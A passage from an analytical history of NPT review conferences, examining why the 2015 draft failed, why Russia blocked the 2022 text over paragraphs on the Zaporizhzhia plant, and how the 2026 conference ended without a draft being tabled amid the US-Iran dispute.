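Feroukhi's final draft called for faster work on Article VI through "concrete benchmarks and timelines as set forth in the present document", but the nineteen points that followed contained few of either. The draft encouraged Russia and the United States to begin talks on further reductions "at an early date", the phrase Article VI had used in 1968 about ending the arms race. It asked the five nuclear-weapon states to engage with one another "over the course of the next review cycle" with a view to rapid reductions, but named no quantity. Its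 review of the past five years recorded that 36 of the 44 states whose ratification the test ban needed had ratified it, one more than in 2010.

Observers disagreed about how much this amounted to. Rauf credited the draft with some concrete benchmarks and timelines, whereas the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found that it added none to the 2010 plan. The European Leadership Network counted two concrete actions, and the text supports that count best:

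- **Reports by the five.** They were to report to the preparatory committee in 2017 and 2019, and the parties would set aside time to examine the reports. The draft encouraged them to include the number, type and status of their warheads, how many weapons they had dismantled, and how much weapons material they held, "without prejudice to national security".
- **A working group.** The UN General Assembly would set up a group open to all states to identify the legal measures that Article VI required. The draft recommended that the group work by consensus.

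The reports would have been a real improvement if the five nuclear-weapon states had filled them in, because regular warhead totals would have provided the baseline that the 2000 and 2010 documents lacked. But each government could leave out whatever it considered sensitive. The working group had a similar weakness, since the five could have insisted on consensus and so stopped it from recommending a ban.

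The draft contained more humanitarian language than the 2010 document, including a statement that the consequences of using nuclear weapons were "significantly graver than many States parties previously understood". France had argued nearly the opposite. By adopting the draft, the parties would also have recognised that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Pugwash (2015), an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, saw this question as the real conflict beneath the Middle East dispute, because it thought the five nuclear-weapon states behaved as though the extension entitled them to keep their weapons permanently.

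### Whether other states would have blocked the text anyway

Several observers doubted that the draft would have passed without the American objection. Kimball and Reif thought that differences over disarmament might have led one or more states to block it. The European Leadership Network thought a coalition of non-nuclear-weapon states might have done so. Rauf reported "imperceptible sighs of relief" among non-nuclear-weapon states that found the disarmament section far too weak and no longer had to object themselves. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found that no non-nuclear-weapon state seemed ready to block the text over disarmament, however dissatisfied it was.

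Several states made serious complaints in their closing statements. Kmentt, speaking for 49 states, described "a reality gap, a credibility gap, a confidence gap, and a moral gap" between the nuclear-weapon states and the rest. Indonesia called merely repeating old commitments unacceptable, and Thailand and Singapore protested that the final version left out paragraphs delegates had negotiated and agreed. But none of these three countries is on record as saying that it would have objected to the draft, and Indonesia also backed the Non-Aligned Movement, which was prepared to let it through. Brazil, Algeria and the Arab Group were also prepared to do so, and the Arab Group had announced its support before the United States spoke.

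Statements made after the American objection deserve less weight, because by then a government could claim without consequence that it would have accepted the draft. But governments could have threatened a veto just as freely, and none did. If the United States had accepted the draft, a state that objected over disarmament would have had to do so alone, in open session, and take the blame for cancelling a Middle East conference that the Arab states had sought for twenty years. It was easier for Austria and its partners to let the text through, record their disappointment, and pursue a ban in the General Assembly, where they had a majority. The draft reaffirmed the commitments of 2000 and 2010, so accepting it would not have meant giving up earlier commitments, which had been the non-aligned states' main worry in 2005.

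The five nuclear-weapon states were probably not an obstacle either. The United States, Britain, Russia and China all indicated that they could accept the disarmament section. France did not make its position clear at the closing session, but it would have been odd for France to reject a text that no longer contained most of the obligations it disliked.

The draft would therefore probably have passed if the United States, Britain and Canada had accepted it. A draft that those three could accept would have been much less certain to pass. To satisfy the United States, Feroukhi would have had to remove the deadline or let the region's governments decide when to meet. She would then have had to ask Egypt and the other Arab states to accept a weak disarmament section with nothing on the Middle East in return. In 2010, the deal on the zone had helped win non-aligned support for a disarmament text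 that many of those states found disappointing. The 2015 draft offered the same exchange, but the three governments rejected its terms on the zone.

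## Why Russia rejected the 2022 text on Ukraine and Zaporizhzhia

The parties planned their tenth review conference for April 2020 but postponed it four times because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When it opened in New York on 1 August 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was in its sixth month. Russian forces had held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, since March. On 26 August Russia objected to several paragraphs on Ukraine in the draft final document. No other government opposed the draft, but the conference ended without adopting it.

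The outlook for the conference was poor even before the war. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, notes that the five nuclear-weapon states had not carried out most of the disarmament steps agreed at earlier conferences, and that arms control between the United States and Russia had almost collapsed. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and President Vladimir Putin made nuclear threats that day and again on 27 April.

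Some Russians expected other governments to exploit the war. On 3 August, Sofya Shestakova of the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation whose director advised Russia's delegation, wrote that the war could give "carte blanche" to those who intended to disrupt the review (in the centre's collection *The Tenth NPT Review Conference (2022)*). Russian diplomats gave a similar explanation when the conference failed.

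The meetings were calmer than many delegates had feared. American diplomats made it known that they would avoid long exchanges of replies with Russia, and the president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, worked to keep tempers down. The Middle East dispute that had ended the 2015 conference caused little trouble. The UN General Assembly had started a separate series of conferences on the zone in 2018, and Egypt and the United States agreed early on a text that only acknowledged the first two sessions.

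### Why an occupied power plant is a treaty matter

Russia's diplomats argued that the other parties were raising subjects with no direct connection to the treaty. The strongest counterargument is that Article III requires Ukraine, as a non-nuclear-weapon state, to keep all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which it can do only if it controls the sites that hold the material. Ukrainian staff still ran the Zaporizhzhia plant, with two of its six reactors operating in August, but Russian forces controlled the site, so Ukraine remained responsible for material it could not protect or guarantee access to.

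Control of a plant also matters because the treaty has different rules for nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards only on facilities they choose to offer. If Russia treated the Zaporizhzhia plant as its own, the nuclear material there, which belongs to Ukraine, a non-nuclear-weapon state, would pass from compulsory inspections to voluntary ones.

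The connection with Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, is looser. News that the Zaporizhzhia plant had been shelled reached New York at the end of the conference's first week, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Governments with reactors had an interest in keeping armies away from them. But the treaty has no rule on attacks against power plants, so the parties could express concern but could not cite an article that had been broken.

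The third connection concerned Ukraine's decision to join the treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. It gave them up and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, the United States and Britain, promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Non-nuclear-weapon states had long complained that such promises were only political, and in 2022 Russia was occupying part of Ukraine despite having made this one.

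### How the wording changed

*Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* (Rosa Hernández and Kimball, 2022) reports that Ukraine and dozens of other countries wanted the final document to hold Russia explicitly responsible for the danger at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia wanted the subject left out. On 18 August its representative told the committee on peaceful uses that any paragraph on Ukraine, however "nominally neutral", would lead to arguments that would "destroy any chance for consensus". Many states objected, and the paragraphs stayed in.

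By then all three main committees were heading for deadlock. Zlauvinen asked Jarmo Viinanen, Finland's ambassador for arms control, to lead private talks on the disarmament and non-proliferation sections among about two dozen states, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists a first draft of the final document dated 22 August and two revisions dated 25 August. In the last days the drafters added, then removed, a sentence that called on Russia by name to return the nuclear facilities to Ukrainian control.

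Zlauvinen put the last version to the conference on Friday 26 August. The 2022 conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* has five paragraphs on the Zaporizhzhia plant or the Budapest Memorandum, none of which names Russia.

| Paragraph | Subject | What the parties would have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Safeguards | "Grave concern" about military activities at or near Ukraine's nuclear sites, and about the Ukrainian authorities' loss of control over them as a result |
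| 35 | Inspectors' access | Support for the IAEA's efforts to reach the plant and other sites in Ukraine and verify their nuclear material |
| 99 | Safety and security | "Grave concern" about Ukraine's nuclear facilities, especially Zaporizhzhia |
| 144 | Security assurances | The importance of all five nuclear-weapon states keeping their existing promises, including those in the Budapest Memorandum |
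| 187.50 | Steps for the next period | The "paramount importance of ensuring control by Ukraine's competent authorities" over nuclear sites in areas of armed conflict, and of access for the IAEA |

The drafters only partly avoided accusing Russia. Paragraph 34 does not identify whose military activities it means, but only Russia's army had taken a Ukrainian nuclear plant, so a reader would know who had caused the loss of control. In paragraph 187.50, the parties would have stressed the importance of Ukrainian control without asking anyone to restore it. VOA's *United Nations Nuclear Treaty Conference*, an American government editorial, described this as a call for the return of control, which was closer to the sentence the drafters had deleted.

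The paragraph on the Budapest Memorandum was even milder. It addressed all five nuclear-weapon states and contained no finding that any of them had broken a promise. Another paragraph used the general language of the UN Charter to express concern about the use of force against any state's territory.

### The objection on the last day

The final session started several hours late, at 7.18 p.m. Zlauvinen told delegates that he had learned of one party's specific objections only at midday, when it was too late to deal with them. The Russian delegate then said there was no consensus. According to the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document*, he said Russia objected to five paragraphs, which he did not identify, and wanted to amend rather than delete them. Igor Vishnevetsky of the Russian foreign ministry called the disputed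 paragraphs "blatantly political in nature".

The UN's summary suggests all five paragraphs Russia objected to were about the power plant, but only four paragraphs in the text mention it by name. The Associated Press also counted four, in a report CKPG Today carried as *Russia blocks final document at nuclear treaty conference*. The fifth may have been the Budapest paragraph or a general one on attacks against nuclear facilities. The Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022) traces the objection to paragraph 34, and its *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT* traces it to paragraphs 34 and 187.50. Both paragraphs concern Ukrainian control of the sites, which was probably the main problem.

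*10th NPT Review Conference* (Batsanov, Chernavskikh and Khlopkov, 2022) explains the objection from a Russian point of view. Batsanov is a former Russian ambassador, and his co-authors work at a Moscow research centre. They understood that Russia would reject any language that criticised it, even implicitly, that could be used to change the situation on the battlefield, or that questioned Crimea's status as part of Russia. The last draft clearly did the first and, from Moscow's point of view, the second, because it supported Ukrainian control of a site that Russian troops held. It did not mention Crimea, though a phrase such as "other facilities and locations within Ukraine" could cover it. Batsanov and his co-authors add that a visit by IAEA experts was never grounds for rejection, since Moscow had agreed to one in April.

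Russia officially blamed Ukraine and its Western backers. Andrey Belousov, a Russian diplomat in Geneva, said they had made the conference their "political hostage", according to TASS's *Kiev and West are to blame for lack of consensus on NPT*. The Russian delegation also argued that a document meant to cover about five years should address global issues rather than one situation that might soon be over.

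Ukraine's representative said the outcome showed how isolated Russia was. France, speaking for about forty countries, demanded that Russia withdraw its forces and return the plant, and accused it of violating the Budapest Memorandum. The American delegate said the draft had, if anything, understated the danger at Zaporizhzhia. Two days later, the US State Department's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Remains Strong Despite Russian Obstructionism* (Patel, 2022) described the blocked language as wording that "merely acknowledged" a grave radiological risk. That description fits paragraph 99 but not paragraph 187.50, which also took a position on who should control the plant.

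### How well Russia's explanation holds up

The argument about a passing situation is weak. Review conferences are supposed to look back as well as forward, and the occupation was the most serious new problem for safeguards in the period under review. Russia's delegate complained at the closing session that the draft did not reflect "events that occurred during the review cycle", including closer military and technical cooperation between nuclear-weapon states and their non-nuclear partners. He evidently accepted that the document should cover recent events, but not the occupation. The situation also did not pass quickly. At the 2026 conference the drafters dropped a paragraph on the plant, apparently because Russia objected, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

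Accounts differ on whether Russia tried to find a compromise. Batsanov and colleagues say that it made several written proposals for acceptable wording and that the drafters ignored them. Russia submitted two papers to the committee on safeguards. But Mukhatzhanova reports that whenever Ukraine's nuclear facilities came up in open meetings, Russia asked for the text to be deleted, and that it apparently did not seek direct talks with other delegations about the wording. Both accounts could be true if Russia put its position in writing and then stopped negotiating. Other delegations took their complaints to the conference president, Zlauvinen, before the evening of 25 August. He had not heard from Russia, so many delegates thought on the last morning that they were about to adopt the document.

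The two sides also disagree about motives. Batsanov and colleagues suspect that some governments had decided before the conference that it would fail, and pushed Russia into blocking the text so that Russia would take the blame. They infer this from the number of other disagreements, which is thin evidence. Their suspicion also fits badly with the removal of Russia's name, since governments that wanted to provoke an objection would have had good reason to keep it. Mukhatzhanova thinks that Russia concluded early on that it could not accept any reference to Ukraine, then waited for the conference to collapse over something else. Her account better explains the late amendments and the Russian delegation's limited engagement on other subjects, although she too is inferring what Moscow intended.

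Russia could have allowed consensus on the document and stated its reservations, as Iraq did in 2000 and the United States did in 2010 over the naming of Israel. But doing so would have hurt Russia more than it hurt either of them. Russian troops were in the plant, and Ukraine could then have said that Russia itself had agreed that Ukrainian authorities should control it. Western governments could not easily give up the mention of control either, because the document would then have expressed concern for the safety of the reactors while ignoring why inspectors and Ukrainian officials could not do their work.

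### What else was in the last draft

Delegates had found wording for most of their disputes apart from Ukraine, often by saying very little. On disarmament, the African Group, Austria, Mexico, Switzerland and others called for benchmarks, timelines and targets, but made few specific proposals. The five nuclear-weapon states rejected the whole idea of measurable progress. The only disarmament commitment with a date was for Russia and the United States to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on a framework to follow New START before that treaty expired in February 2026. Other parties could have checked then whether the two had a new agreement, but the commitment was only to negotiate.

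Most of the other disarmament provisions repeated old ones. The parties would have expressed deep concern at the lack of tangible progress in reducing arsenals since 2015. Eight of the 44 states whose ratification the test ban treaty needs had still not ratified it, the same number as in 2015. As in the 2015 draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would have reported twice between conferences, but only as far as they thought their national security allowed. China kept a call to stop producing material for nuclear weapons until a treaty was agreed out of the text. According to the lawyers' group LCNP (2022), it was the only one of the five that had not declared such a halt.

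The longest new commitments were about reducing the risk of nuclear war. The five nuclear-weapon states would have promised to keep their weapons at the lowest possible alert levels, maintain communication lines that would work in a crisis, and talk regularly about their doctrines. The draft also specified that these measures were no substitute for disarmament, which mattered to states that feared the five would make their arsenals safer instead of smaller.

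Delegates could not agree on which nuclear threats to condemn. Britain, France and the United States wanted to condemn threats made to coerce or blackmail others, but not those that "serve defensive purposes". Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and many others wanted to condemn all nuclear threats. They worried that condemning only Russia's would mean accepting the standing threat on which every policy of nuclear deterrence depends. The three Western nuclear powers could not condemn every threat without condemning their own defence policies. The draft therefore committed the five nuclear-weapon states only to refrain from "inflammatory rhetoric".

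After 2015, Austria and others had campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. Their campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted in 2017 and entered into force in January 2021. None of the five nuclear-weapon states had joined, and they claimed that it undermined the NPT. Its supporters wanted the conference to recognise that it helped to carry out Article VI, but settled for a paragraph noting that it was in force and that its members had met.

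Naval reactors were a newer subject. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines, probably fuelled by weapons-usable highly enriched uranium. Standard safeguards agreements let a non-nuclear-weapon state withdraw nuclear material from routine inspection for non-explosive military uses such as submarine propulsion. China and Indonesia, among others, worried about the precedent. The compromise merely noted that the topic was "of interest" and that states pursuing such reactors should deal openly with the IAEA. Batsanov and colleagues still thought this was a gain for Beijing and Moscow, because the parties would have recognised for the first time that the question was serious.

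### Who would have accepted it

Few non-nuclear-weapon states liked the draft. Mexico, speaking for supporters of the prohibition treaty, said it fell far short of advancing disarmament. Cuba thought adopting it would not have reduced the nuclear threat, and Iran called the language on the Middle East zone the weakest it had ever seen. Alexander Kmentt of Austria called the text "very disappointing" and regretted that a conference could now agree only when no delegation wanted the blame for breaking consensus. But Costa Rica said it had been prepared to join the consensus, and Egypt said the New Agenda Coalition had also been prepared to join, though reluctantly.

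As in 2015, these statements came only after the objection, so they are weaker evidence than Mukhatzhanova's report that by the morning of 26 August no government had told the president it would reject the text. She concludes that every party except Russia was ready to accept it. The main doubt concerns Iran. According to rumours, it might block the document because Egypt and the United States had drafted the Middle East paragraphs largely between themselves and left it out. But Iran took part in Viinanen's talks and did not object at the closing session.

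Russia's delegate insisted that many other parties were unhappy enough to oppose the text, but none did. China regretted the lack of agreement but did not support Russia's objection. Before they left, the parties agreed to meet again in 2026 and set up a working group on strengthening the review process.

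## How the 2026 conference ended without a text being put forward

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had a final draft but concluded that it could not pass, so he did not ask the parties to decide on it. In 2015 and 2022, governments had rejected a final draft in open session on the last day.

### The months before the conference

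New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. At the conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's offer to respect the old limits for one more year. The United States wanted talks among all five nuclear-weapon states instead. Its representative, Christopher Yeaw, criticised China's growing arsenal and accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in 2020. According to Flatoff and Kimball, China's Sun Xiaobo answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others.

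In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which were under IAEA safeguards. On 28 February 2026 they began a second war against Iran, and strikes continued into April. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), the attacks broke the agency's continuous knowledge of where Iran's nuclear material was.

The war caused a dispute on the first day of the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran as a vice-president, a largely ceremonial post, and Iran got the post despite a lengthy objection led by the United States. By the last morning, four states, including the United Arab Emirates, had dissociated themselves from Iran's election, and a footnote in the conference's report records their dissociation.

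### An early draft and a short one

Viet circulated a full draft on Wednesday 6 May, in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 first saw one in the last week. He called it "Draft Zero" to signal that others would follow. It was also shorter than the 2022 draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, counted 91 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones after the preamble, whereas the 2022 draft had 187 paragraphs of review and 102 about the future. Viet left out language that might start an argument without adding much. He wanted the three main committees to negotiate this text instead of writing their own reports.

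Sources disagree about how many drafts there were and what to call the last one. Viet told the closing meeting that he had put forward "four versions", while Flatoff and Kimball call the last text the fifth, probably because Viet was not counting Draft Zero. Rauf and Elbahtimy call the last text "CRP.4", and Elbahtimy took the new number as a sign that it was almost final. But Viet gave its symbol that morning as CRP.2/Rev.4, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The UN's account of the closing meeting has the same number, so the last text was a fourth revision of Draft Zero.

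| Text | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero (CRP.2) | 6 May | 13 pages. Named Iran, North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | Dropped the mention of attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | 93 operative paragraphs. Asked the United States and Russia to keep to New START's limits |
| Rev.3 | 21 May, early morning | 45 operative paragraphs. Dropped New START, human control over nuclear weapons and a general expression of concern about Ukraine's nuclear sites. Added a tougher sentence on Iran |
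| Rev.4 | Night of 21–22 May | 8 pages. Dropped North Korea, nuclear sharing and the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Iran paragraph in brackets |

The early start gave delegations more time, but they did not use it to bargain. In the committees they proposed their national positions as amendments, and all three committees ended the third week with purely procedural reports. On Monday 18 May Viet asked the whole conference to go through Rev.2 paragraph by paragraph. After two full sessions, delegates had not finished commenting on the preamble. Elbahtimy thinks this method was bound to fail, because each government cares intensely about a few subjects and will give way on one only if it gains on another. Delegates cannot make such trades one paragraph at a time.

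The next day Viet moved the talks behind closed doors. Presidents in 2010, 2015 and 2022 had picked a small group of states to negotiate for the rest. Viet consulted all the political groups instead, and Rauf praises him for it. But the 2010 group had brought the most likely objectors together to write the text, and nothing comparable happened in 2026. Mexico complained at the end that nobody had really tried to build a package that balanced every side's priorities. On Thursday 21 May Viet asked delegates to stop improving paragraphs and to judge Rev.3 as a whole, according to *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* in NPT News in Review, a bulletin of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

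The five nuclear-weapon states also benefited from the early draft, because they had more than two weeks to work on it. They were quarrelling in public about one another's arsenals but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, cooperated "methodically" to remove specific commitments. Rev.2, for example, urged the five to keep their weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert and to agree on exchanging data. Rev.3 only called on them to "explore voluntary measures", as Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go*.

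### What the cuts removed

Three subjects disappeared from the draft on the last night. One was the removal of nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula, which had a paragraph in Rev.3. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia pushed to delete the paragraph and South Korea objected. At the close, South Korea's delegate regretted that the parties could not send even a simple message about North Korea's weapons.

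A paragraph in Rev.3 had also recalled the IAEA director general's five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces still occupied. The principles concern the plant's safety, so the paragraph avoided the question of who should control it, which was probably what Russia had mainly objected to in 2022. But Russia opposed any mention of the plant, and the paragraph was deleted.

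The third deletion concerned nuclear sharing. The United States keeps about a hundred nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, whose air forces train to deliver them. Iran and many non-aligned states say this breaches the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. NATO governments reply that the arrangements are older than the treaty and that the bombs stay under American control until the moment of use. The deleted sentence in Rev.3 only noted that the issue was under discussion. Rauf thinks the deletion pleased nobody, because critics saw an attempt to hide the issue and defenders lost a harmless sentence.

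Earlier cuts had weakened the draft's section on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the drafters removed references to no first use and to the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely. They also removed a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, which Rauf says only Russia had opposed. The last draft replaced a call for a successor to New START with a paragraph on "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" (paragraph 4). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that this was weaker than Article VI, which already obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate.

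The draft was also weaker on earlier promises. Rauf's comparison of the last two versions shows that the parties would only have "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, although the Arms Control Association thought that adopting the draft would have reaffirmed them. Non-aligned states had feared this kind of weakening in 2005, when several of them preferred no document to a weak one.

### What survived on nuclear testing

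The last draft still included support for the test-ban treaty, although the United States tried to remove it. In paragraph 8, the parties stressed that the nuclear-weapon states need to ratify the treaty and keep their national moratoriums on test explosions. They also commended the treaty's monitoring system, a worldwide network that detects explosions.

The paragraph mattered more than similar ones in earlier documents because support for the test ban had weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine of the 44 states that must ratify the ban before it can enter into force had not done so, one more than in 2022. Those nine now included three of the five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia and China. Rauf adds that the United States was reportedly considering a return to testing.

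He is gloomier about the text, because the drafters deleted a passage recognising a norm against testing. He thinks the deletion would make it easier for a government to resume testing. That goes too far, since paragraph 8 still asked the five to keep their moratoriums, and a government that tested would have gone against a request it had just accepted. Although the United States resisted the test-ban treaty itself, it joined Britain and France the day before the conference ended in a statement supporting better monitoring, so that all five would keep to the treaty's standard of no explosive yield.

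### The bracketed paragraph on Iran

Paragraph 15 was the only part of the last draft still in square brackets, meaning that delegates had not agreed on it. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, prints it in full. It is a single sentence in four parts. The parties would have:

- underscored the importance of complying with the treaty;
- expressed serious concern about "unresolved non-compliance" with safeguards;
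- called for a prompt return to compliance;
- emphasised "in this context, that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The first three parts mention no state by name. Only the last mentions Iran, and the words "in this context" connect it to the breaches described just before. The parties would not have found Iran in breach, but any reader would have known they meant Iran. The last part mostly restated Iran's existing duty under Article II. The word "never" perhaps added something, because a state can leave the treaty by giving notice and the sentence makes no exception for that.

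The paragraph had changed a great deal in two weeks. The personal blog Soldier of the Pen compares the versions in *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Draft Zero expressed concern that the IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance, and it supported a diplomatic solution. A separate paragraph noted "the grave concerns expressed at the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities", but Draft Zero did not name an attacker. Rev.1 still addressed Iran's conduct but no longer mentioned the attacks, and Iran protested the omission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). Rev.3 also dropped the support for a diplomatic solution.

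The American case rested on safeguards. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance, and earlier drafts referred to undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places Iran had not reported. Iran was also refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The American delegate told the closing meeting that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched "to levels with no civilian purpose". Britain said Iran had failed to cooperate fully with the IAEA for more than two decades, and France, Germany and Norway also raised concerns about its compliance. A conference meant to review the treaty could hardly do so without mentioning the most serious safeguards dispute of the period.

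Iran argued that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the inspected facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and that it was unfair for a document to criticise the victim and ignore the attack. It submitted a paper demanding that the attacks be condemned and those responsible be held legally accountable. Its delegate told the closing meeting that 168 pupils had died in their classrooms on the first day of the war, and accused the attackers of misusing the conference to spread the claim that Iran had been two weeks from a bomb. Rauf supports Iran's complaint. He says the strikes made the sites impossible to inspect, and that Western governments then demanded inspections without mentioning the strikes.

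His argument covers only part of the American case. The bombing can explain why inspectors lost track of material at the damaged sites, but not the undeclared material found elsewhere or the disputes that began twenty years earlier. Iran's complaint about balance is stronger. In the last draft, the parties would have strongly urged all states to refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. This was firmer than the appeal for "maximum restraint" in Draft Zero, but it avoided naming the United States, while a separate sentence named Iran. The drafters also deleted the references to North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia, which made Iran stand out even more.

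In 2000 the parties solved a similar problem with Iraq by reporting what the IAEA had and had not been able to verify, and Iraq let the text through with reservations. The drafters in 2026 tried something similar in earlier versions, which referred to the Board's finding and to cooperation with inspectors. But unlike Iraq in 2000, Iran was at war with the state that wanted to name it. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping the reference and Iran refused to accept it.

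### The decision not to table the draft

On the morning of Friday 22 May the conference spent twelve minutes on its procedural report and the dates of the next meetings. Viet then said he understood that Rev.4 could not achieve consensus, and suspended the session for more consultations. When it resumed at about 5 p.m., he announced, "I do not intend to put the document forward for adoption."

The president could have tabled the draft, which means formally asking the conference to decide on it. Elbahtimy describes this as one of a president's strongest powers. A government that dislikes a tabled text must either let it pass or reject it in front of everyone. In 2000, fear of public blame helped persuade Russia to agree.

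In 2026, however, the president, Viet, would have had to choose which text to table. Iran would have objected if he had kept paragraph 15, and the United States would have objected if he had removed it, so he would have been deciding which of two governments at war with each other took the blame. He told reporters that he had other options but wanted to maintain his neutrality. Rauf heard that China had suggested the course Viet took.

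Not putting a text forward spared Iran and the United States an awkward scene. Iran would have had to reject a sentence about never acquiring nuclear weapons, which its enemies could easily have presented as a confession. The United States would have had to block the whole document because it did not name one country. As the text became weaker and more general, others had less to gain from publicly supporting it. Elbahtimy noticed that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the last draft, so a lone objector would have faced less moral pressure than in 2000.

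But the parties lost a public record of each state's position on the text. In 2022 everybody knew which state had blocked the text, and it was fairly clear that the others would have accepted it. After the 2026 conference the American delegate said that his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4 and that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage". Iran's mission blamed the United States and its allies on social media, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Russia said it deeply regretted that Viet had not tabled the draft. None of the three governments had to act on what it said, and states with other complaints never had to decide whether to block the text over them.

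The United States then tried to save part of the draft by proposing that the conference adopt paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. These paragraphs included a duty for the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports, though the last draft had weakened it. Japan supported the proposal. China objected to picking out one part of a package, and Russia also rejected the proposal. Chatham House counts Iran among the opponents too. Viet found no consensus, and the proposal failed.

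The conference issued a "Final Document" (NPT/CONF.2026/52), but it contains no agreed review of the treaty and no commitments for the next period. The United Nations lists it in three parts, which cover how the conference organised its work, the documents the conference issued, and summary records with a list of participants.

### Whether Iran was the only obstacle

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the conference as the third in a row to deadlock over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even though they cannot ignore them. That description fits Iran poorly, because the dispute was about whether a state had kept its safeguards agreement and whether others may bomb inspected sites, and both questions concern the treaty's central bargain. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues,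 more narrowly and more plausibly, that a review conference cannot settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and that governments need to do so through sustained diplomacy elsewhere.

Others think the emphasis on Iran is misleading. Chatham House calls the Iran conflict the primary cause but says the text might have failed anyway, because several countries were ready to hinder agreement, whereas Russia had acted alone in 2022. Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the focus on Iran hides the draft's own shortcomings. Rauf calls Iran the proximate cause and blames the nuclear-armed states and their allies, which had kept any meaningful disarmament commitment out of the text. He quotes the American delegate's closing remark that the treaty is called a non-proliferation treaty, not a disarmament treaty.

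Unlike Goodman, Rauf and Wan mainly explain why the document would have been worth little, and the successive drafts support them. It is harder to establish whether the parties would have adopted it anyway. Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section, though he named the language on Iran as a very important reason. The Arab Group complained that the last draft reflected none of its main demands, and European states, Japan and South Korea disliked the final deletions. But only Iran is on record as ready to block Rev.4, and the United States and Russia both spoke as though they could have accepted it. In 2015 and 2022 many unhappy governments were prepared to let a weak text through. They would probably have done the same in 2026 if Washington and Tehran had found a sentence they could both accept, but the two found none in four weeks.

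Governments also disagreed about how much the failure mattered. Viet called it "disastrous" for the treaty. Andrey Belousov, who had led the Russian delegation, said on 9 June that Russia did not see it as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). He pointed out that the treaty remained in force and that all parties had confirmed their commitment to it and agreed to continue the reviews. These points are accurate but incomplete, and the position suited Russia, a nuclear-weapon state that had accepted no new commitment and had seen Zaporizhzhia dropped from the last draft despite sharp European criticism during the conference. Elbahtimy rejects the general argument that the treaty can do without agreed documents. He thinks a treaty draws its strength from the political authority its members give it, and that three failures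 in a row have reduced that authority.

*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), a November 2026 assessment for UNIDIR, found that the disagreements continued after the conference in all three of the treaty's main areas: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Netherlands and several other states had proposed holding the next review conference in 2030, after two preparatory sessions instead of three, but there was no consensus for this. The preparatory committee will meet in Vienna in July 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the twelfth review conference will follow in New York in 2031.

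## Which explanations fit both the successes and the failures

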